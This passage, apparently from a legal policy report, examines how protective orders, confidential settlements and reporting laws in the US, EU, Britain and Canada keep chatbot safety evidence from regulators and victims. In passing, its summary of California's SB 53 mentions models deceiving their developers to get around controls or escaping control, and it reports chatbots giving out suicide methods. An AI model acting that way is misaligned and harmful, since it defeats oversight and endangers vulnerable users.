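| First plaintiff receives | $2 million | $4.75 million | $2.75 million more, for something she values at $500,000 |
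| Company expects to pay | $7 million | $4.75 million | $2.25 million less |
| Later victims expect to receive | $5 million | Nothing | $5 million less |

The company and the first plaintiff share money that later victims would otherwise have received. Her lawyer, who takes a one-third fee, earns about $1.58 million instead of $667,000. The later victims have no say because they don't know about the test, and some of them may not have been hurt yet.

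The table also leaves out anyone who would have stopped using the product after a warning and avoided injury. The company could still fix the product quietly, and it has some incentive to, since each new injury could lead to another lawsuit. But secrecy weakens that incentive by making it harder for injured people to learn that they have a claim.

The value of silence depends heavily on the assumptions. If the chance of further claims is 2% instead of 10%, silence is worth at most $1 million. Silence is also worth little if the test is already public, or if 20 other plaintiffs have it and one of them refuses to settle. A company facing many similar lawsuits may therefore want to settle them together, as Character.AI and Google did, although saving legal costs is also a good reason to do so.

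Courts rarely learn how much of a settlement paid for silence, but a tax dispute once forced a judge to estimate it. The basketball player Dennis Rodman kicked a cameraman, Eugene Amos, during a game in 1997 and paid him $200,000 to settle. The United States taxes payments for silence but not compensation for physical injuries. In 2003 the US Tax Court decided that $80,000 of the settlement was for promises such as keeping quiet and not defaming Rodman. This is a rough estimate from one unusual case, so it is weak evidence of what an AI company would pay.

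### The case for confidentiality

Some plaintiffs want secrecy for themselves. A teenager who had sexual conversations with a chatbot may not want classmates to read about them, and a family that receives millions of dollars may worry about relatives and swindlers. Without confidentiality, some people might not sue, and the company would then not have to pay or disclose anything.

Confidentiality can also get victims paid sooner. After a crane collapse in New York, a judge temporarily sealed the settlement terms because the parties had made confidentiality a condition, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. The judge feared that publishing the terms could undo the deal and make defendants less willing to negotiate in the remaining cases. Without a settlement, a family with medical bills might wait years for a trial and then lose.

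Companies also worry that a large published payment will attract people with weak claims. In the bargaining example, suppose the product had not harmed 20 of the 50 later claimants. Then $2 million of the expected $5 million would go to people who should receive nothing, and secrecy would prevent that. But a company would seldom pay $1 million to someone with no evidence, so the example probably overstates how much secrecy would save.

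These arguments support keeping the amount and the victim's personal details secret much more strongly than they support hiding a defect. In 2001 a Massachusetts judge refused to seal the settlement records in a case against a carmaker over a death that the plaintiff blamed on a faulty door latch. Both sides had asked for secrecy, but the judge thought a seal would hide information about harmful products and help the company avoid other claims. An AI company could protect a family's privacy and keep the payment secret while leaving everyone free to discuss how its chatbot failed.

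Companies may reply that they will pay less if the facts stay public. The bargaining example suggests they are right, but part of the higher payment for secrecy comes at the expense of later victims.

### How often settlements are secret

*Sealed Settlement Agreements in Federal District Court* (2004), by the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, is the best-known count of sealed settlements. It examined 288,846 civil cases in 52 federal districts and found sealed settlement agreements in 1,270 of them, or 0.44%. In about 97% of those 1,270 cases the complaint was unsealed, so the public could still read the accusations.

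This figure includes only settlement agreements filed with a court under seal, so it does not show that secret settlements are rare, although people sometimes cite it for that purpose. If Snap and K.G.M. signed a private contract and never filed it, a study using the same method would not count it.

The number of private agreements could be much larger. The legal scholars Theodore Eisenberg and Charlotte Lanvers estimated that about two-thirds of the civil cases they studied in two federal districts settled. At that rate, about 193,000 of the Federal Judicial Center's cases would have settled. If just one in ten of those settlements included a secrecy clause, there would be about 19,000 secret agreements, 15 times as many as the researchers found. The one-in-ten share is an assumption, because nobody can count private clauses from court files.

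The study is also more than 20 years old and leaves out state courts. And a count of secret agreements can't show how many hid a danger, because some conceal only the settlement amount, while others may hide a hazard that nobody else knows about.

### Settlements that publish the evidence

A settlement can also require a company to release its records. Minnesota and the insurer Blue Cross sued the major cigarette companies in 1994 and settled in May 1998, near the end of a trial. The companies agreed to pay for a public depository in Minneapolis holding millions of pages of their internal documents. Later that year, they settled with 46 other states and agreed to put documents online. The University of California, San Francisco now runs a searchable archive of more than 14 million tobacco industry documents. Researchers have used these documents to study how the companies hid what they knew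 about smoking.

Opioid lawsuits produced a similar archive. When Purdue settled with West Virginia in 2004, the state's evidence stayed sealed. But in 2021 the consulting firm McKinsey settled with nearly all the states over its advice to opioid makers, agreeing to pay $573 million and release tens of thousands of documents. The drug maker Mallinckrodt later released more than 1.4 million documents as part of its bankruptcy. The University of California, San Francisco and Johns Hopkins University publish the McKinsey and Mallinckrodt documents together.

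A similar term for an AI company might read, "Within 90 days, the company will give a university library the safety tests, launch approvals and incident reports that it produced in discovery. It may remove users' identities, working weapon instructions and source code, but must list every document it withholds and give the reason." An independent reviewer could check the removals. The company could also agree to keep the model version involved in the case and let outside researchers test it for problems that the company's own tests didn't cover.

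The cost need not be large. If 200,000 documents needed two minutes of review each, the work would take about 6,700 hours and cost $400,000 at $60 an hour. The company's lawyers would already have checked many of the documents during discovery. Anonymizing chat logs would cost more, so the archive might hold only summaries of those.

The short deadline matters because AI products change quickly. Many of the tobacco documents were decades old when the public first saw them, but people were still smoking much the same product. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT less than two years after releasing it, so an archive that opened five years after a lawsuit would mostly help historians and the designers of later models.

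State governments negotiated most of these publication terms, probably because they sue partly to protect the public and can afford to keep litigating. The eight attorneys general suing OpenAI could ask for such a term. A single family could too, but the plaintiff in the bargaining example would give up $2.75 million by insisting on it.

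## Getting evidence from lawsuits to regulators

A public archive mostly helps after a case has ended. A regulator that could demand a fix needs the evidence while people are still using the product. Regulators can usually read evidence without publishing it, so trade secrets are a weaker reason for keeping a test report from a safety agency than from a newspaper. However, no general US rule requires lawyers to report hazards they find in discovery, and a protective order may forbid them from doing so.

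### Asking the court

The most dependable route is a sharing provision in the protective order, because the lawyer then doesn't need permission to write to the agency. The provision can still fail if its wording is too narrow, for example if it covers only federal agencies but a state attorney general is investigating.

A provision that merely allows lawyers to give evidence to regulators fails if they choose not to use it. In 2001 The New York Times reported that a group of plaintiffs' lawyers and a safety consultant had spotted a pattern of failures in Firestone tyres in 1996 but did not tell the federal road safety agency for four years. They feared that an investigation that found no defect would hurt their clients' cases. About 190 of the 203 deaths known by 2001 happened after 1996. Requiring lawyers to report a continuing danger would remove that choice.

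If the protective order has no sharing provision, the plaintiff or an agency that intervenes in the case has to ask the judge to modify it. The company will usually reply that it handed over the documents because the order promised confidentiality. That argument is weaker under a blanket order, because no judge decided that the particular documents deserved protection.

An agency has to request the evidence formally. In *Martindell v. ITT*, a 1979 case in New York, federal prosecutors asked informally for deposition transcripts covered by a protective order, and the courts refused. Even a formal motion can come too late if the lawyers have already returned or destroyed their copies.

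### Subpoenas and grand juries

An agency can seek documents directly from a company with a subpoena or a civil investigative demand, which is a written order to produce documents or answer questions before any lawsuit begins. A protective order does not stop the company from handing over its own copies. Courts generally enforce a demand that is within the agency's authority, reasonably specific and relevant to the investigation.

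An agency can demand documents from the company, but it has to suspect a problem first, and the company can spend months negotiating over what it must produce. The agency could instead ask the plaintiff's lawyer, who has already picked out the important documents, but that demand would conflict with the protective order. Congress lets a Justice Department demand for discovery material override a protective order in cases involving antitrust or fraud against the government, but no equivalent law exists for AI safety.

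State attorneys general can use similar powers together. Parameter, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that a coalition led by New York Attorney General Letitia James subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026. The subpoena covered subjects such as advertising, vulnerable users and how the company's AI responds to people.

A grand jury, a panel of citizens that investigates possible crimes with a prosecutor, can also subpoena discovery material. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether the subpoena overrides a protective order covering that material. The Third Circuit's *In re Grand Jury* (2002) describes three approaches. In the Fourth, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits, the subpoena always overrides the order. In the First and Third, it does so unless the person resisting the subpoena shows "exceptional circumstances" that clearly favour secrecy. In the Second, which covers Manhattan, the order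 blocks the subpoena unless the judge should not have granted the order or the prosecutors show extraordinary circumstances or a compelling need.

The Third Circuit's case began with a business lawsuit in New Jersey, in which the plaintiff and several associates testified under a stipulated protective order. Prosecutors then investigated the plaintiff and his wife for fraud and tax evasion, and a grand jury subpoenaed his lawyer for the transcripts. The court enforced the subpoena, partly because a protective order could otherwise shield a witness who had lied under oath by keeping prosecutors from seeing the testimony that would prove it.

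Under this rule, a witness who knows that prosecutors can get her testimony may invoke her constitutional right against self-incrimination and refuse to answer, so the family suing may learn less. The Third Circuit thought judges could manage this problem, for instance by delaying discovery until the criminal investigation ends. Companies have no right against self-incrimination, so the rule should have little effect on whether they hand over test reports and emails.

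The Ninth Circuit applied its stricter rule in 2010 to an investigation of price-fixing in liquid-crystal displays. Crowell & Moring's *Court of Appeals Rules That Grand Jury Subpoenas Trump Civil Protective Orders* reports that the subpoenas went to law firms on both sides of a civil case. The court said it found no improper collusion between the government and the civil lawyers, so a plaintiff's lawyer should not offer to collect evidence for prosecutors.

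Under these rules, a federal grand jury in San Francisco could get OpenAI's discovery documents more easily than one in Manhattan. But the grand jury would have to be investigating a crime, and releasing a dangerous chatbot is not necessarily a crime. Grand jury secrecy rules also limit what prosecutors can share, so the evidence might never reach a safety regulator.

### When someone can report without permission

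An employee who learned of a hazard at work does not need a judge's permission to report it, because she did not learn of it through discovery. Her employment contract may still require secrecy. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) (SB 53) limits such contracts. It took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

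Under SB 53, these developers may not use a contract or policy to stop certain employees from reporting a danger to the state attorney general or a federal authority. The rule covers employees whose jobs involve assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act's transparency rules or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

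If a company punishes a whistleblower and she sues, she has to show that her report probably contributed to the punishment. If she does, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have punished her even without the report.

This protection would probably not help a tester who finds that a chatbot encourages suicide, because such deaths happen one at a time. California's older whistleblower law might protect her if she reasonably believes the company is breaking a law. Contractors are worse off because lawmakers removed them from SB 53's whistleblower protections, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

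Federal law also protects some disclosures to the government. A company may not enforce a confidentiality agreement to stop someone from telling the Securities and Exchange Commission about a possible securities violation, such as lying to investors about a safety test. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a person is not liable under trade secret law for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official solely to report a suspected violation of law.

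None of this clearly lets anyone disobey a protective order. SB 53 restricts a developer's own rules, policies and contracts, not court orders. A person who thinks an order is wrong must normally obey it until a court changes it.

| Who knows about the danger | What may require silence | Can this person volunteer it to an agency? |
|---|---|---|
| A plaintiff's lawyer or expert who read a test report in discovery | The protective order | Only with a sharing provision, the company's consent or a judge's permission |
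| A parent who has settled | The settlement contract | It depends on the contract's exceptions and state law; a protective order may still cover documents from discovery |
| A safety employee at a large AI developer in California | An employment contract | Yes, to the state attorney general or a federal authority, if SB 53 covers the danger |
| A contractor who tests models | A contract | SB 53 gives no protection, but another law might |
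| The company | Usually nothing | Yes |

A judge might refuse to enforce a contract that would hide a serious danger from an agency, even if no statute covers the report. But a parent who could lose a settlement payment can't count on that.

Employee reports are the least reliable way to get evidence to regulators because they depend on someone willing to risk their career. An employee may also know that a test failed without knowing whether the company later fixed the problem. The main advantage of these reports is speed, since an employee may know about a test months or years before any lawyer asks for records of it.

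### Reports that do not depend on a plaintiff

A company can also be legally required to report injuries or lawsuits to a regulator, even if the plaintiffs have promised to keep them secret. Congress created one such requirement in 2000, after the Firestone tire failures. Under the resulting early-warning rules, larger vehicle makers send the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) quarterly reports on deaths, injuries and property damage, as well as the numbers of consumer complaints and warranty claims.

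Lawsuits and settlements both count as claims under these rules, so the maker must report a claim of death or injury even if it settled the claim confidentially. NHTSA publishes data on deaths and injuries but keeps much of the rest confidential, including warranty figures.

The rules have not always worked. In 2015 Honda agreed to pay $70 million in penalties after failing to report 1,729 claims of death and injury, along with some warranty claims, over about 11 years. General Motors had been subject to the rules for years when it recalled the Chevrolet Cobalt in 2014. A report of a fatal crash might draw NHTSA's attention, but it does not include the internal engineering documents that a plaintiff's lawyer has found.

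For other consumer products, section 37 of the Consumer Product Safety Act requires a manufacturer to report to the Consumer Product Safety Commission if at least three lawsuits over the same model, each alleging death or grievous injury, end in a settlement or a judgment for the plaintiff within a two-year period. The report is due within 30 days after the third settlement or judgment. It does not have to include the settlement amount, and the commission may not publish what the manufacturer submits.

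The two-year periods are fixed, and the current one ends on 31 December 2026. A manufacturer that settled two cases over deaths in December 2026 and two more in January 2027 would not have to report any of them under section 37, unless it had other cases in either period.

Section 37 may not apply to chatbots. The act defines a consumer product as an "article", which clearly includes a talking toy but may not include an online service such as ChatGPT. If it did, a federal agency could learn of deaths linked to one model after three confidential settlements, without any family having to speak.

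Automated driving has a stronger reporting rule. Under an NHTSA order first issued in 2021 and amended in June 2025, companies must report serious crashes involving automated driving systems or advanced driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot. Crashes involving driver assistance are covered only if the system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. If a crash killed someone or sent someone to hospital, the company must report it within five days of learning about it. Learning about a crash through a lawsuit counts, so a company that had missed a crash would have to report it after a family sued. Companies can ask NHTSA to withhold some details, such as the software version and the description of what happened.

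SB 53 created the first comparable duty for the largest AI models. Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Critical incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, a death or injury caused by losing control of a model, and a death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights. They also include some cases in which, outside of testing, a model deceives its developer to get around controls.

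New York's version, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that brought it closer to California's law and put the state's Department of Financial Services in charge of enforcing it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the text of the amendments, defines an incident in nearly the same way as California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report one, starting when they determine that it has happened or learn enough to reasonably believe that it has. Unlike earlier drafts, the final law has no whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

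| Reporting duty | Deadline | Does a lawsuit or settlement trigger it? | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle early-warning rules | Quarterly | Yes, both count as claims | Data on deaths, injuries and property damage |
| Section 37 | 30 days after the third case | Yes, three settlements or losses over one model | Nothing from the report |
| NHTSA's crash-reporting order | 5 days for serious crashes | A lawsuit can, if it tells the company about a crash | Crash reports, with some details removed |
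| SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent danger | No | Yearly anonymous summaries, from 2027 |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours, or 24 hours for an imminent danger | No | Yearly anonymous summaries, from 2028 |

A lawsuit could still have an indirect effect under SB 53 and the RAISE Act if the developer learned of an incident from it. But most of the injuries in current AI lawsuits fall outside both laws. The Tumbler Ridge shooting killed or wounded 35 people, which is below the threshold of more than 50, and the chatbot's role might not qualify either. A company could settle dozens of suicide cases without having to report any of them under either law.

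Developers must also send both states regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from using models internally. The public cannot get these summaries or the incident reports through public records requests, but that exemption does not by itself stop a plaintiff from requesting the developer's copies in discovery if they are relevant. SB 53 also helps preserve evidence by requiring a developer that redacts a published safety document to keep the unredacted information for five years. Lawyers could therefore request it even if the model is no longer in use.

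Federal action could weaken these state laws. In late 2025 the White House issued an executive order that aimed to limit state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts in broadband funding, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so only an act of Congress or a court ruling could override these laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. Both states can accept a report made under an equally strict federal rule in place of the one their own laws require, though in New York the developer would still have to send the state a copy.

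### Florida's complaint against OpenAI

A state attorney general can investigate a company in private and then describe the evidence in a public complaint, which most safety agencies can't do as easily. Florida's consumer protection law lets the attorney general subpoena documents and witnesses before suing. Attorney General James Uthmeier announced an investigation of OpenAI on 9 April 2026, as Fabbro (2026) reported in *Florida AG Says Launched An Investigation Into OpenAI, ChatGPT*. He sued the company and Sam Altman on 1 June.

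The Florida Attorney General's 83-page *Complaint* (2026) identifies no document that the state obtained by subpoena. Its footnotes mostly cite news reports, academic studies and OpenAI's own statements. The state says it investigated the matters in the complaint and makes its allegations on "information and belief", except those about the defendants' public statements. The state may have internal documents that it chose not to quote.

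Much of the most useful evidence in the complaint came from other people's lawsuits. The state quotes ChatGPT's messages to Adam Raine from his parents' complaint. It also quotes the chatbot's conversations with the man accused of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, from a complaint by a victim's widow. The state cites a transcript posted on the online forum LessWrong for a deposition in which Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, discussed his concerns about Altman. It also uses testimony from the Musk trial, including former director Tasha McCauley's claim that OpenAI had a "toxic culture of lying".

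None of this required a sharing provision or a judge's permission, because the material was already public. Unsealing a record can therefore help a regulator as much as a newspaper. But the state also repeated weaknesses in its sources. For example, it alleges that OpenAI cut months of GPT-4o safety testing to one week and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time. It supports these claims with quotations from press reports. The company's test schedule and launch approvals would be much better evidence.

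The states suing Meta investigated it for about two years before filing a heavily redacted complaint in 2023. An attorney general who promises confidentiality to get documents quickly can still use them in the state's case, but may have to redact the complaint at first, which would delay their publication.

Florida asked for a temporary injunction against OpenAI and Altman on 28 September, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026). The request gives the state another chance to present internal evidence to a judge.

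A private law firm, Keller Postman, also signed Florida's complaint. States often hire such firms. Their lawyers may have handled similar cases for families and may still be bound by the protective orders in those cases.

### A lawyer with a dangerous test report

Suppose a family is suing an AI company in San Francisco. Its lawyer finds a confidential report, dated last month, showing that the chatbot now on sale gives workable suicide methods in 9 of 100 test conversations. The company has no plan to fix it, and the protective order has no sharing provision. The lawyer could lawfully take these steps:

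1. Read the order again for any exception that covers agencies or emergencies, and discuss the plan with the family.
2. Report what the order does not cover. The lawyer can send the state attorney general or the Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer protection agency, the family's own chat logs and any public court papers. Hinting that the agency should ask for "last month's test" could breach the order.
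3. Ask the company in writing to fix the fault, tell the agency itself or agree to the disclosure, and give it a short deadline, such as two days.
4. If it refuses, file an emergency motion to modify the order. The lawyer should ask to give one report to one named agency, which would keep it confidential, and should file the report under temporary seal with an expert's statement about the continuing danger.
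5. If an agency subpoenas the report in the meantime, notify the company as the order requires, and hand the report over unless the company gets a court to block it.
6. If the judge refuses the motion, ask a higher court to review the decision and obey the order while waiting.
7. Reject any settlement term that would prevent the family or the lawyer from contacting agencies, and ask the judge to let the lawyer keep the report until the question is resolved.

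The lawyer may take the second and third steps on the same day, and should not wait weeks for an agency to reply before filing the motion. A routine motion might take five weeks to decide. If the fault injures one user a day, 35 users would be injured in that time, compared with five if the judge rules within five days.

The American Bar Association's model ethics rules let a lawyer reveal a client's confidential information to prevent reasonably certain death or serious injury. That exception limits the lawyer's duty to the client but does not override a court order. A lawyer who leaked the report might warn people sooner, but the court could hold her in contempt, and the company would have a strong argument for keeping its next test results from her.

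## Evidence and court records in the European Union, Britain and Canada

The San Francisco lawyer in the last example had read the chatbot's test report because US discovery forced the company to hand it over. In most of Europe, the family might never see it. Courts in continental Europe generally expect each side to prove its case with its own documents. When a judge does order the other side to produce evidence, the party asking often has to specify the exact document, which a family can't do if it doesn't know the test report exists. BEUC (2025), a European consumer group, complains that courts often require this even in collective lawsuits, where EU law lets them order disclosure.

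English and Canadian courts order disclosure much more readily, but anyone who receives a document that way may use it only for that lawsuit, even without a protective order. Ireland, an EU member whose legal system resembles England's, has similar rules.

At a seminar in the European Parliament in November 2026, Megan Garcia spoke about the death of her son Sewell. Michael McNamara, an Irish member, said a parent may see what a chatbot told a child, but it is much harder to learn how the company designed the chatbot to respond to a lonely or distressed child (Renew Europe's *When AI chatbots harm children, who is responsible?* (2026)).

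Suppose a 16-year-old girl dies by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot. Her parents have her phone, but their chances of getting the company's tests of how the chatbot answers suicidal teenagers depend on where they sue.

### Ordered disclosure under the EU directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if the manufacturers were not careless. Each member state must write the directive into its own law. As corrected in May 2026, it applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. It covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm.

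According to the directive's preamble, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* (2024), software counts as a product, including an AI system that runs on the company's own servers. A warning label does not make a defective product safe, and the company has to allow for the foreseeable behaviour of children.

The company could still point out that the preamble excludes information, such as the contents of an e-book, and argue that the chatbot's messages are information too. The parents could answer that the software wrote the messages and that its safeguards failed. They seem to have the better argument, because the preamble also makes a manufacturer responsible if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. The company might also argue that the old rules from 1985 apply because it launched the chatbot before December 2026. Courts will have to decide whether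 a new model inside an old app is a new product.

If the directive applies, the parents could use Article 9 to get the tests:

1. They file the lawsuit, because Article 9 gives them no right to evidence beforehand.
2. They present enough facts and evidence to make their claim plausible. Chats in which the bot discussed suicide methods with their daughter would probably do.
3. They ask for relevant evidence that the company has. The judge must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, so a request for the self-harm tests of the version she used should do better than a request for every safety record.
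4. The judge weighs the company's trade secrets and other people's privacy. A trade secret can still be subject to disclosure, but the judge can restrict its use both during the case and afterwards.
5. The judge may make the company present the evidence in a form the parents can understand.

The last step could matter a lot for AI tests, which may consist of thousands of raw conversations. The law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) says a company might have to compile or sort its evidence before handing it over. The firm also warns that many EU countries do not treat messages with a company's in-house lawyers as privileged. An Article 9 order might therefore reach some emails that a US company could withhold at home.

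The company can request evidence from the parents as well, if it shows that it needs the evidence for its defence.

### If the company withholds the tests

Under Article 10, the court must presume that the chatbot was defective if the company fails to disclose the evidence. The company can try to rebut the presumption, but would have to do so without the tests it refused to produce.

The parents would also need to show that the defect caused their daughter's death. The court presumes that it did if the harm is "of a kind typically consistent with the defect". The company would probably point to other causes, such as earlier depression. If technical complexity makes causation excessively difficult to prove even after disclosure, the court must presume it once the parents show that it is likely.

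The presumption helps the parents win compensation, but it may do little to inform anyone else. Suppose the chatbot gave dangerous answers in 40 of 100 test conversations. If the company discloses this result, the parents will almost certainly prove a defect. If it refuses, the court presumes a defect and nobody outside the company learns the result. The directive provides for compensation but not punitive damages, so a company with terrible results might lose little more in this case by hiding them than by disclosing them.

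A company with good test results has a strong reason to produce them, so a refusal suggests that the results are bad. But a regulator or an engineer could not learn from the refusal what to fix.

Article 9 covers only evidence that the company still has. National law determines how courts handle tests that the company deleted before the lawsuit.

### Which countries have adopted it

Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and many were slow to do so. Less than four months before the deadline, the law firm Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve others had draft laws, and Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands were the furthest along. The firm found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

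Slovakia has since finished implementing the directive, according to Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026), a law firm's survey of central and south-eastern Europe with entries as late as 27 November. Austria, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Poland and Romania had not. At least four of the 27 EU countries have therefore finished, and perhaps a few more, since the survey does not cover Germany or western Europe.

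If the parents live in a country that missed the deadline, they generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. Their judge should interpret existing national law to fit the directive where possible, but can't contradict the law's plain meaning.

German businesses objected to the disclosure rules in particular. The national chamber of commerce argued that the rules contradict basic principles of German civil procedure and invite fishing for evidence (DIHK's *Stellungnahme Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026)). The German government apparently expects the rules to have little effect, since its bill, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), estimates that they could cost businesses about €26,000 a year in total. At €200 an hour, that would pay for 130 hours of legal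 work, and a single dispute over an AI company's tests could easily take more.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed another directive for lawsuits over carelessness with AI. The Commission wanted to fill a gap in the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. The Act makes companies keep records about "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but gives injured people no right to see them.

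The proposal, set out in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)496*, would have added several powers for cases involving high-risk systems:

- A court could order disclosure before a lawsuit, if the person had a plausible claim and the company had refused to hand over the evidence.
- After someone sued, a court could order the preservation of evidence.
- A court could also order disclosure from a business that used the system, even if nobody had sued that business.
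- If a defendant in a lawsuit disobeyed an order, the court would presume that it had broken the duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove. The defendant could rebut this.

Disclosure before a lawsuit would have been the most valuable of these, because a family could have found out whether it had a case before paying to bring one.

But the proposal might not have helped the parents in the example. The AI Act does not automatically treat a general chatbot as high-risk. The Commission also saw no need to cover harm that a person causes by acting on an AI system's information or advice, and a chatbot company would surely argue that a suicide fits that description. The proposal would have been more useful to a job applicant rejected by biased software, because the Product Liability Directive does not allow claims for discrimination alone.

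The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and formally withdrew it that October, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025). Commissioner Jozef Síkela later blamed "big reluctance" among national governments (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). Parliament's internal market committee had also called the proposal premature and unnecessary, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, also links the withdrawal to the Commission's drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive.

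In an October 2026 debate, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules, while Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, said the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. The Act may make companies safer, but it doesn't resolve the complaint about evidence. Brando Benifei, one of the Act's negotiators, told Tech Policy Press that a fine can punish a company without compensating the victim. The Commission has said it will consider whether to propose something else.

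### England: disclosure with strings attached

In an English injury case, the court normally orders each side to search for and disclose the documents it relies on and those that hurt its case or help its opponent. Parents suing an AI company should therefore get relevant safety tests without having to identify each one. In some cases, a judge can order disclosure before a lawsuit begins.

Under Rule 31.22 of the Civil Procedure Rules, the parents may use the tests only for that lawsuit. They can't show them to a reporter, a regulator or another family unless the judge gives permission or the company and the documents' owner agree.

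The English limit on using a document ends when someone reads it aloud or refers to it at a public hearing, or when the judge reads it for such a hearing. The judge can still restrict its use after that. A document filed in court but not used at a hearing normally stays restricted, unlike a judicial record in the United States.

Outsiders who want copies of court documents rely mostly on *Cape Intermediate Holdings v. Dring*, which the UK Supreme Court decided in 2019. Cape had made asbestos boards, and employers' insurers sued it to recover some of the compensation they had paid to sick workers. The two sides settled after a six-week trial in 2017, before the judge gave judgment. A support group for asbestos victims then asked for the trial documents, which it hoped would show what the industry had known about the danger.

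The Supreme Court held that judges may let outsiders see documents that the parties put before the court and referred to at a hearing. According to *Access granted*, by the law firm Kennedys, the court said access "should not be limited by what the judge has chosen to read". Settling after a trial therefore doesn't necessarily keep the evidence from the public.

But an outsider has no automatic right to the documents. She has to explain why she wants them and how access would advance open justice, and the judge weighs that against the possible harm and the work involved. In most US courts, by contrast, the side that wants secrecy has to justify it. The UK Supreme Court agreed with the victims' group on the principle but sent its request for further documents back to the High Court.

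The Supreme Court also urged the bodies that write court rules to look at the problem, which led to a two-year pilot that began on 1 January 2026. Parties must now upload documents such as their written arguments, witness statements and expert reports to a public website after using them at a public hearing (JMW's *Practice Direction 51ZH and the New Era of Public Access to Documents*). Anyone can read them without applying to the court or telling the parties, according to Solicitors Journal's *Open justice by default*. The parties must also upload documents attached to an expert's report, so a safety test could become public.

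The pilot would not help the girl's parents, because it covers only London's commercial and financial courts, which do not hear ordinary injury claims. It could apply if the chatbot company sued its insurer over who should pay the parents. If the pilot succeeds, it will probably expand next to the Business and Property Courts, according to The Academy of Experts' *Pilot for Access to Public Domain Documents*. Those courts don't normally hear injury claims either.

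### Canada: the undertaking and the open court

Canadian provinces have broad discovery, in which each side must produce its relevant documents and answer questions under oath. In return, the law treats each side as having promised to use what it receives only for that lawsuit. Ontario's written rules include this promise, called an undertaking, and end it once someone files the evidence with the court or refers to it at a hearing. If OpenAI succeeds in moving the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits from California to Canada, a similar undertaking would automatically cover the records it hands over.

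A judge can release someone from the undertaking if the public interest in disclosure outweighs the reasons for confidentiality. *Juman v. Doucette* (2008) concerned a childcare worker and a toddler who had suffered a brain injury. The Supreme Court of Canada held that a party who learns of a possible crime in discovery must normally get a court's permission before telling the police, but may go to them directly if there is an immediate and serious danger. A lawyer who found that a chatbot was giving out workable suicide methods might rely on this exception. Asking a judge would still be safer, since the danger in *Juman* was not of that kind and the company would dispute whether the chatbot's danger was immediate.

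Anyone who wants to seal a Canadian court record has to meet the test from *Sherman Estate v. Donovan* (2021). The billionaires Barry and Honey Sherman were found dead in their Toronto home in 2017, and police treated the deaths as murders. The trustees of their estates had the inheritance files sealed to protect the family's privacy and safety, and Toronto Star reporter Kevin Donovan challenged the order.

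The Supreme Court of Canada unanimously ruled for Donovan. To close a record, a person must prove that openness poses a serious risk to an important public interest, that no reasonable alternative would prevent the risk, and that the benefits of secrecy outweigh its harms. Privacy counts as such an interest only if disclosure would threaten someone's dignity by exposing intimate details of their life. The court found that the inheritance files were not that sensitive and that the danger to the family was speculative.

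A girl's conversations about suicide could easily meet this standard. In *Sierra Club v. Canada* (2002), the same court accepted that protecting confidential business information can be a public interest, but not if the company's only concern is losing business. A count of the tests on suicide that the company's AI failed would therefore be harder to seal than the girl's conversations or the technical details that OpenAI kept secret in Ontario.

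Canadian judges can also protect a child without hiding the evidence. In *A.B. v. Bragg Communications* (2012), a 15-year-old girl went to court to find out who had made a fake Facebook profile of her. The Supreme Court of Canada let her keep her name secret but refused to ban publication of the parts of the profile that did not identify her.

### The same request in four courts

The table compares what would happen to the parents' request for the safety tests.

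| Court | Do the parents get the tests? | May they publish them? | What if the company refuses? |
|---|---|---|---|
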